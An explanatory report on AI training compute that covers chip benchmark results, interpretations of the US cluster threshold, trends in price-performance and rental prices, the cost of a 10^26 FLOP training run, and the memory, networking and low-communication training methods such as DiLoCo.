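| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 Rubin | 16 | 4,100 |

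The Llama results come from Nvidia's report on the 2025 round and its June 2026 successor. The record time fell from 10 minutes to about 7, but only because the cluster had 60% more chips. Total chip-minutes rose by 13%. Record times are therefore a poor guide to chip speed unless the clusters have the same number of chips.

In the November 2026 round, 1,024 Rubin chips took about half as long as 1,024 GB300s on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia (2026) reports smaller per-chip gains of 1.4 to 1.6 times on the other six tests, and a median of 1.5 times across all seven. The data sheets list gains of 1.6 times at 16 bits, 2.3 times at 4 bits and 3.5 times at 8 bits. Only the 16-bit figure is close to the speedup most users would have seen.

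*Vera Rubin NVL72*, a commentary from January 2026, had predicted this well. It forecast that Rubin would be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 on most software not specially adapted to it, depending on whether computation or communication was the bottleneck. Links between chips are only about twice as fast as in the previous generation, which limits the benefit of faster arithmetic.

A new chip's measured speedup can also exceed the one its data sheet suggests. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in the June 2026 round, though its peak speed is the same at 8 and 16 bits and only 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Nvidia credits the GB300's larger memory and power budget.

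In Rubin's data sheet, Nvidia projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200 chips. The best test results for the two steps from the GB200 to Rubin are gains of 1.6 and 2 times, which would multiply to 3.2 if they applied to the same model. Nvidia may get closer to a fourfold gain as its software improves, as it did with the GB300.

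Nvidia is no longer the only company using 4-bit training for these tests. AMD (2026), its main rival in graphics chips, used a 4-bit method for both language-model tests it entered in June 2026.

Adding chips reduces efficiency only slightly at moderate scale. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips cut the DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about four. But the June entry, with 8,192 Blackwell chips, used twice as many chip-minutes as the 1,024 GB300s did in November. Better software explains some of that difference, but splitting a few minutes' work among so many chips is also wasteful. A run that lasts 100 days can use fewer chips and avoid much of this waste.

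The speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3 give a more realistic estimate for the run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 35,000 H800s, 8,200 GB300s or 4,200 Rubin chips over 100 days. The Rubin figure assumes that the chip's advantage in the November test carries over to a full run. It is five times the 830 chips implied by the 4-bit data-sheet speed, but still about 88% below the H800 figure.

### What the 10^20 threshold would cover

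The US cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second applies to a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, not its measured speed. The definition in the Federal Register does not specify a number format, and the choice of format changes the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two for the H100 and almost nine for Rubin.

| Chip | Chips at 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Speed × bits (TPP per chip) | Chips at 1.6 billion TPP |
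|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | – | – | 5,000 | 321,000 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – | 15,800 | 101,000 |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 | 36,000 | 44,400 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 60,000 | 26,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 | 140,000 | 11,400 |

An owner of 20,000 Rubin chips could argue that the cluster is below the threshold because developers still do much of their training in 16-bit numbers. A regulator could answer that the rule refers to the theoretical maximum for AI training, and that Nvidia's data sheet lists 35 PFLOP/s under "NVFP4 Training", which would put the cluster at seven times the threshold.

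Neither reading fits the original purpose well. The 16-bit reading would exempt clusters of fewer than 25,000 chips, but at Rubin's estimated speed on DeepSeek-V3, a cluster of 25,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. The 4-bit reading would cover a cluster of 2,900 chips, which would need almost five months for the same run. That cluster would fill about 40 racks and need about 7 megawatts, based on Nvidia's estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips.

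A precision-normalised measure, such as the TPP used in export law, reduces the ambiguity. Using TPP, Epoch AI finds that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2016. Counting operations in each chip's shortest format without adjusting for precision would make the ratio four times larger, because the P100's shortest format is 16 bits and the GB300's is 4.

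In this measure, the cluster threshold is 10^20 operations per second multiplied by 16 bits, or 1.6 billion TPP. As the last column of the table shows, the threshold remains 101,000 chips for H100s and becomes 11,400 for Rubin.

Such a rule must still specify which format to use when a chip's TPP differs between formats. Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 140,000 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The table uses the highest value, which makes the export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equal to about 86 Rubin chips, little more than a single rack, compared with 760 H100s. With the 16-bit value, the threshold would equal 188 Rubin chips.

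TPP counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, though there is no deep reason for that exact ratio. It undervalues 4-bit operations if they train a model almost as well, but it also overvalues them because chips fall well short of their 4-bit peak in real training. On DeepSeek-V3, the two errors roughly cancel out. The measured speeds imply that a GB300 is worth 4.3 H800s and a Rubin chip about 8.3, while their TPP is 3.8 and 8.8 times that of an H100 or H800. Counting only 16-bit operations would give 2.5 and 4.0, and counting operations in each chip's shortest format would give 7.6 and 17.7. TPP predicts DeepSeek-V3's training speed much better than either unweighted count, but this is only one model, and the H800 figure comes from 2024 software that developers could now improve on.

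## Computing power per dollar, bought and rented

Faster chips reduce the cost of a training run only if their price rises by a smaller percentage than their speed. This has long been true for buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. But hourly rental prices rose in 2026, and they rose fastest for newer chips. By December, a training run of 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers probably cost more on rented B200s than on rented H100s, which are older and slower.

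### How fast performance per dollar has grown

The trend in price-performance depends heavily on the number format used to measure speed. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) covers about 13 years of graphics chips. The price of a given speed was falling at a rate that would cut it tenfold in 17 years for 32-bit numbers, 10 years for 16-bit numbers, and 5 years for 16-bit multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies and adds in a single step.

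Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, Rahman (2024) estimated that price-performance improved by about 30% a year, close to the 35% annual growth that Epoch AI assumes when calculating the longest sensible training run.

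| Estimate | Chips and format | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | GPUs, 32-bit | 15% | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, 16-bit | 26% | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, 16-bit multiply-add | 58% | 1.5 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | All GPUs | 32% | 2.5 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 2.07 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Fastest GPUs | 26% | 2.95 |
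| Rahman | AI hardware | 30% | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips sold from 2023 to 2025, TPP | 49% | 1.7 |

Some popular estimates of progress are much higher. Under "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, GPU speed doubles about every 13 months, without accounting for price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this rate comes from comparing older chips' 16-bit speeds with newer chips' 4-bit speeds, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Number formats also cannot keep getting shorter, so this source of growth will run out.

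Epoch AI's 2026 estimate differs from the others because it covers what customers bought, not just what was on sale. For each quarter, it divides the total TPP (speed times bits) of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The data cover 24 chips, with prices in 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%.

Computing power per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, whose price hardly changed. It then about doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a gain of only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the switch was nearly complete. Because growth came in steps, a trend line is a poor guide to any single year. The next step probably depends on how quickly Rubin replaces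 Blackwell and at what price.

The fitted growth rate of 49% a year is probably a high estimate. Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6×10^11 to 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, a 2.5-fold increase, or 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because most of the increase came in the middle of the period.

The other reason is the GB300, which accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter. Epoch AI appears to rate it by its 4-bit speed, which gives a TPP of 60,000, rather than its 16-bit speed, which gives 40,000. With the 16-bit value, average growth from the first quarter to the last falls to about 31% a year, in line with the older estimates. Developers should expect growth of roughly 30% a year if they train in 16-bit numbers, and more if they can use shorter formats.

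Over a longer period, the TPP measure gives the same rate of improvement as the 2026 estimate. The GB300 has 200 times the TPP of the 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. Counting only 16-bit speed lowers the gain to about 25-fold, or 43% a year.

Most of the growth in the computing power that customers buy has come from higher spending. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose 16-fold over the same three years, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Because price-performance also improved 2.5-fold, customers acquired about 40 times as much computing power in the last quarter as in the first.

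### What the purchase figures leave out

These figures use peak speed. If a new chip achieves a smaller share of its peak than the old one did, as Rubin did in Nvidia's tests, its real gain per dollar is smaller than the gain calculated from peak speed.

They also cover only the accelerator itself. Another Epoch AI series divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so it includes the server and the links between its chips. It adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry, whereas the 2026 estimate uses consumer prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* measures 32-bit speed, which understates what modern chips can do in training. None of these series includes electricity, cooling or buildings.

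In the 2026 data, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price, and Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. The comparison favors Google because Epoch AI prices a TPU at roughly what it costs Google, which designs its own chips and pays manufacturing partners to make them. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. Amazon's Trainium2, at 4.4 times the H100, benefits from the same difference in pricing. A company that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin.

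Export controls raise the price of computing power for some buyers. The H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, provided 0.32 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, so a Chinese company that bought H20s legally paid about three times as much for the same peak performance. Buyers still spent $4.4 billion on H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

Existing chips have become cheaper only slowly. Epoch AI uses H100 prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. Price-performance improves mainly because new chips are much faster and somewhat more expensive, so a buyer waiting for an old model's price to collapse may wait a long time. Rental prices for older chips did not collapse in 2026 either.

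### Why rents rose in 2026

Developers usually rent AI chips from one of the large general cloud companies or from a "neocloud", a company that specialises in renting them out. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

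Even so, the March price was below that of early 2023, when contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By April 2026 the range was $2.10 to $2.70. The firm's composite index, which combines contract surveys with other market prices and gives more weight to the large clouds, did not show the increase, staying between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. Providers of on-demand chips, which customers can rent without a long commitment, tend to keep the same price for months, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes.

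By February, on-demand H100s had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others offered $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Much of the new demand came from AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and from image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months. AI companies also kept their old chips when contracts expired, so few H100s returned to the market.

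Memory prices made the shortage worse. In early 2026, contract prices for ordinary server memory were heading for about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some neoclouds then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the cost, which left fewer chips to rent. The high-bandwidth memory packaged with accelerators was also getting more expensive. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's blog, puts the purchase price of a B200 at about $40,000 in late 2025 and argues that replacing it a year later would cost more.

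Rental prices rose most for newer chips. The data company Ornn's price index for the B200 reached a record $6.11 an hour on May 30, then slipped, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would reach that level again (TechNews, *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高*, 2026). *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ornn's index was at $8.92 by early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis' index for the same chip rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same period, and a new index from Platts was at $8.24.

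The publishers' prices for the same chip in the same week differ by a third because they draw on different sellers. Most of the available data come from neoclouds, while the large clouds do more of their business through long contracts. The publishers still agree on the direction of prices. Silicon Data, another index publisher, found that the spot price of a B200 (the price for immediate use) rose by 28% from May to November. Twelve-month contracts rose by 22% and 24-month contracts by 14%, while H100 and A100 rents rose much less, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

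Some evidence from late November points to a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say that AI start-ups are trying to sublet rented servers they no longer need. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic was returning chips. But $11 is still above every B200 index, so average rents could be rising even as an expensive seller cuts its price.

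The new US export rule on remote access may also have freed up chips that Chinese companies had been renting. The head of one neocloud estimated this capacity at perhaps one gigawatt, which would be roughly 480,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis' ratio of chips to power. He did not expect it to cause a glut. Ornn saw one small drop in on-demand prices after the rule, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand.

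Falling token prices are a longer-lasting threat to GPU rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that AI companies cut their prices per token during 2026 while GPU rents went up. Usage grew, but customers' spending slowed sharply, especially among the businesses that use AI most. If that continues, AI companies will find it hard to keep paying higher rents. Some investors still expect rents to rise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund, has predicted rents of hundreds of dollars an hour once AI systems greatly speed up AI research.

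### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours or 31 million B200-hours. The table shows what those hours cost at the prices above and at two H100 prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Chip | Kind of price | Date | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
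|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million |
| H100 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |
| H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million |
| H100 | Advertised on-demand, median | October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | $248 million |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | Early September 2026 | $5.52 | $170 million |
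| B200 | Ornn index | Early September 2026 | $6.38 | $197 million |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | Early December 2026 | $6.62 | $204 million |
| B200 | Platts index | Early December 2026 | $8.24 | $254 million |
| B200 | Ornn index | Early December 2026 | $8.92 | $275 million |

The cost of the run on one-year H100 contracts rose by $46 million in five months. At the October 2026 price of completed rentals, the run would have cost nearly twice the $100 million minimum in California's vetoed bill SB 1047.

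A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit work per hour as an H100, so it is cheaper for that work only if its rent is less than 2.3 times as high. With H100s at $2.74, B200s would have to rent for less than $6.23. In September, SemiAnalysis' B200 figure was below that threshold and Ornn's was slightly above it. By December, every B200 index was above it. The comparison is imperfect because the H100 price dates from October. For B200s to be cheaper in December, H100 rents would have had to rise to $2.91 using SemiAnalysis' B200 index, or $3.92 using Ornn's. The second increase seems unlikely, given how much more slowly H100 rents were rising.

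Shorter number formats could reverse the result. In the tests on DeepSeek-V3 described earlier, a GB300 did the work of about 4.3 H800s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at $10.85 an hour on November 28, about four times the October price of an H100. If the B300 had the same 4.3-fold advantage over the H100, a run would cost slightly less on B300s than on H100s, though the H800 figure comes from older software.

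Besides price, the limited supply of H100s is a reason to choose newer chips. Finishing the training run in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, and a customer who struggles to find 64 will not find that many at the market price.

Contract length affects the cost more than the choice of chip does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At about 480 GB300s per megawatt, that is roughly $9.50 an hour per GB300 for the shortest contracts and $2.30 to $4.40 for the longest. With GB300s and 16-bit numbers, the run would cost about $264 million at the short-term price and $64 million to $124 million at the five-year prices.

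These are rough conversions, since the contracts cover different chips and count power in different ways. Part of the gap also reflects timing, because the cheapest contract, between the data-centre company IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, before most of the rise in rents. Long contracts do not always bring a discount, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April 2026 that some companies were so anxious to secure chips that they even paid more for long contracts than the on-demand price.

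A five-year contract also commits the customer to paying for the full term. At IREN's price, 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 GB300s, would cost $2.4 billion over the five years. Those chips could finish the run in 48 days, so the contract makes sense only for a company that has work for them afterwards.

### Owners, renters and labs

For a company that buys its chips, the B200 is still a better deal than the H100. Finishing the run in 100 days would take 12,900 B200s, costing about $514 million at $40,000 each, or 29,000 H100s, costing about $760 million at their 2025 price. Both figures exclude servers, networking and buildings. If chips lose 28% of their value in a year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, the B200s would lose about $44 million in value during the run and the H100s about $65 million.

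That assumption looks too pessimistic for 2026, when a shortage kept old chips valuable. Ornn estimates that renting out a B200 at current rates recovers its purchase price in about nine months. A chip that is never idle brings in about $58,600 over nine months at $8.92 an hour, well above the price of the chip alone.

A renter with no long-term contract pays the current market price. Annual improvements in hardware price-performance do little to lower that price until chip owners compete to pass on the savings, and in 2026 they had no need to. In December, a start-up planning one large training run would probably have had to pay $200 million or more, and it would still have had to find available chips.

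A large lab that already owns its chips, or rents them under an old contract, pays far less in cash, but its true cost includes what it could have earned by using them for something else. Renting out 12,900 B200s for 100 days at Ornn's December price would bring in $275 million, about six times the chips' loss of value under Cottier and colleagues' method. The lab might not get that much, because offering thousands of chips at once could push the price down. If it used them to serve its own customers instead, the falling price of tokens would matter more to it than the rising price of GPUs.

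## Memory and networking limits on small clusters

The chip counts given so far divide training compute by chip speed, which assumes that the cluster can store the model and that its chips can exchange data quickly enough to stay busy. The memory requirement is easier to meet. About 81 H100s can hold Llama 3.1 405B during training, though they would need about 38 years to finish the run. Exchanging data quickly enough is harder, and developers have usually had to put their chips in one place with very fast links. Since 2023, researchers have shown that training can work with much less communication, but the largest public run over the internet used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

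### What the chips must hold

During training, the cluster's high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with each chip) normally holds the weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations. The weights are the model's parameters. Each parameter has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the model's error. The optimiser is the algorithm that uses the gradients to update the parameters, and its state consists of a 32-bit master copy of the weights and two running averages for each parameter. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that are used in the backward pass.

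The first three depend only on the number of parameters. In ordinary 16-bit training they take about 16 bytes per parameter:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B (TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 0.8 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.8 |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 1.6 |
| Two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 3.2 |
| Total before activations | 16 | 6.5 |

The minimum memory requirement is equivalent to 81 chips with 80 GB each, such as the H100, or 23 with 288 GB each, such as Rubin. According to Nvidia, a rack of 72 GB200s has 13.4 TB, twice the minimum.

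Activations also take up memory, and the amount grows with the number of tokens the chips process at once. A developer short of memory can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. This requires at most one extra forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token on top of the usual six, so the run takes up to a third longer.

Finishing a training run in a reasonable time usually requires far more chips than fitting the model in memory does. One GB200 rack would take about 17 years to train Llama 3.1 405B at 40% utilisation. The 3,000 H100s that could do it in a year have 240 TB of memory in total, enough for 37 copies of the model and its optimiser state. Memory becomes a constraint when chips cannot share it, for example when slow links separate small groups of chips and each group must hold a complete copy.

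### Sharding, offloading and mixture-of-experts models

No single chip can hold 6.5 TB, so developers use sharding, in which each chip stores a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Across Meta's 16,384 H100s, the 6.5 TB would come to only 0.4 GB per chip. When the chips reach a layer, they collect its weights from one another, use them and discard them, which increases network traffic.

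Offloading moves data the chip does not currently need into the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper but much slower to reach. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used both sharding and offloading. Each participant had at least eight B200s and held a complete copy of a 72-billion-parameter model, sharded across those chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the copy takes 1.15 TB of the roughly 1.5 TB available on eight chips. The training method also needed a buffer with one number per parameter. The software kept this buffer off the chips while they trained, then swapped it with part of the optimiser state when the participants communicated.

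Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory relative to their training compute, because the cluster has to store the inactive parameters too. At 16 bytes each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 10.7 TB, which fills the memory of 134 chips with 80 GB each. That is two-thirds more memory than Llama 3.1 405B needs, for less than a tenth of the training compute. Developers can reduce the figure by storing the running averages in shorter formats. The latest model from Marin, an open project, has 535 billion parameters but activates 23 billion per token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). It would need about 8.6 TB at 16 bytes per parameter.

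### Memory has grown more slowly than speed

An 80 GB A100 has about 256 GB of memory for each PFLOP/s of 16-bit speed. The H100 has 81 GB and Rubin has 72 GB, or only 16 GB for each PFLOP/s of 8-bit speed. A cluster of new chips therefore has less memory than an older cluster of the same speed, but still plenty for a large run. The 4,200 Rubin chips that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would have 1.2 million GB, enough for almost 190 copies of Llama 3.1 405B with its optimiser state.

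Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, also matters. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares three generations of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, arithmetic speed rose about eightfold, while memory bandwidth rose 3.7-fold. Nvidia has since narrowed the gap for 16-bit arithmetic, but not for 8-bit. Rubin's bandwidth of 22 TB/s is 6.6 times the H100's, while its 16-bit speed is four times as high and its 8-bit speed almost nine times.

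An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-adds per second on 8-bit numbers but read or write only 3.35 TB per second. To stay busy, it must do about 300 multiply-adds for every byte it moves. Large matrices make this possible because the chip uses each number many times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that square matrices need about 900 numbers on each side to reach this ratio. Splitting a model among more chips shrinks each chip's share of a matrix, and if the share falls below that size, the chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough.

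### Four ways to divide the work

With data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so each chip calculates part of each result and the chips must combine the parts before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its activations to the chip with the next block. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts (the alternative parts of a layer) on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

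The table simplifies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for how many numbers the chips send in one training step. "Tokens" is the number of tokens processed per step, and "width" is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

| Method | What the chips send | Numbers sent per step, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | 2 × parameters × (copies − 1) |
| Tensor | Partial results, at every layer | 4 × tokens × width × layers × (chips − 1) |
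| Pipeline | Activations, between blocks of layers | 2 × tokens × width × (blocks − 1) |
| Expert | Tokens' activations, at every layer | About 2 × tokens × width × layers |

The expert formula assumes that each token goes to one expert per layer. Many current models use several, which increases the traffic.

Tensor parallelism requires by far the most communication between chips. Splitting every layer of a 126-layer model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, among eight chips makes each chip receive about 220 times as much data per token as crosses one boundary between pipeline stages.

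Pipelines need little bandwidth but leave chips idle for part of each step. The last chip is idle until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first chip is idle while it waits for the gradients to come back. With p blocks and m pieces of text per step, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. For 16 blocks, that is 48% with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. Newer schedules fill this idle time by postponing calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

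Data parallelism sends a lot of data, but only once per step. For Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit gradients, each copy of the model has to receive about 1.6 TB. In Meta's largest configuration, 128 chips shared each copy, so each chip received about 13 GB. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), this takes a quarter of a second, while the calculations for the step take about six seconds.

### From 8 linked chips to 72

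Developers keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a small group of chips with the fastest links, and use pipeline and data parallelism between groups. For years, the group was one server with eight chips joined by Nvidia's NVLink. OpenAI's GPT-4 ran on A100s in groups of this size, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. In one of their examples, NVLink carries 600 GB per second for each chip, twelve times as much as the network between servers.

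Nvidia's GB200 extended the group to a whole rack of 72 chips, all connected through NVLink switches. Rubin racks also have 72 chips. Google has long built larger groups. It can connect 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs, although each has direct links only to its neighbours.

Networks between servers have also become faster. The specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use work out at 50 Gbit/s per chip for V100 servers, 200 for A100s and 400 for H100s. This eightfold increase kept pace with arithmetic speed overall, but from the A100 to the H100, network speed only doubled while arithmetic speed tripled.

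Larger groups help mixture-of-experts models most, because tokens travel between experts at every layer. Nvidia explains that small delays add up until communication takes longer than the calculation it overlaps with, after which adding chips stops making training faster. Traffic between groups is lighter and less frequent than traffic within them. Group size matters less for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a 2025 test on Llama 3.1 405B, 512 Blackwell chips were 2.2 times as fast as 512 chips of the H100's generation, slightly less than the increase in peak speed.

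The Marin run shows how far training a mixture-of-experts model can fall short of the chips' peak speed. It uses 11 GB200 racks, or 792 chips, for about three months to perform 2.7×10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is about 440 trillion FLOP/s per chip, less than a fifth of the 16-bit peak. The team had to write its own expert-parallel code because the software it used had no mature version for GPUs, so better software might raise the figure. The team had also just moved from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's chips (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026).

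*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. People had considered this unfeasible, partly because of the links between chips.

Microsoft trained the Llama benchmark on a much larger cluster of 8,192 GB200s in 128 racks, using 64 of the 72 chips in each rack. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), the company's account, identifies communication overhead and system stability as the main influences on training speed at that size.

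### Limits on very large runs

Communication gets harder as a run grows, because more chips have to share each step. A developer can give them more work by processing more tokens per step, but the gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and beyond a "critical batch size" more text barely improves it. Extra chips can then only divide the same work into smaller pieces.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the scale at which memory and networking limits start to reduce utilisation. For a dense model on H100s, utilisation is a fifth below what a single chip can sustain once the run reaches about 2×10^28 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the same drop occurs at 7×10^28 FLOP. A100s can train a dense model with 3×10^28 FLOP before the drop, slightly more than H100s can. Although A100s are slower chips, their network is faster relative to their arithmetic.

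A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time an operation takes, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 9 millionths of a second for a matrix multiplication and its accompanying communication. Their model has 100 blocks, each needing four such operations in sequence, so a training step takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. A three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on 8.6×10^15 tokens, enough for about 4.3×10^14 parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By the six-operations rule, this run takes about 2×10^31 FLOP, and adding chips could not make it larger.

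Both estimates are uncertain by at least a factor of ten. If the useful number of tokens per step grows with training compute as fast as DeepSeek's early experiments suggest, utilisation stays high up to 3×10^33 FLOP. Better hardware raises the limits less, unless several hardware properties improve together. For dense models on H100s, cutting latency tenfold raises the first limit from 2×10^28 to 10^29 FLOP, connecting every chip at NVLink speeds raises it to 4×10^29 FLOP, and doing both raises it to 5×10^31 FLOP.

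None of this restricts runs near today's legal thresholds. A run of 2×10^28 FLOP is 200 times the American model threshold and would occupy about 6.5 million H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. Power may be a problem sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run split among a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

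### Training with little communication

Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the gradients of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days per step, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights, and a second optimiser uses this average as a gradient to update the shared model. Every site continues training from the updated model. If the sites synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 1/500 as much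 data, and Douillard's team found that this caused only a small loss of quality.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In later experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites, far more than anyone has tested, would need six times the compute of a single cluster for the same result.

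A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which avoids peaks in traffic. When sites exchange data as 4-bit numbers, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. But every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Sites send fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and leaves out sites that have failed.

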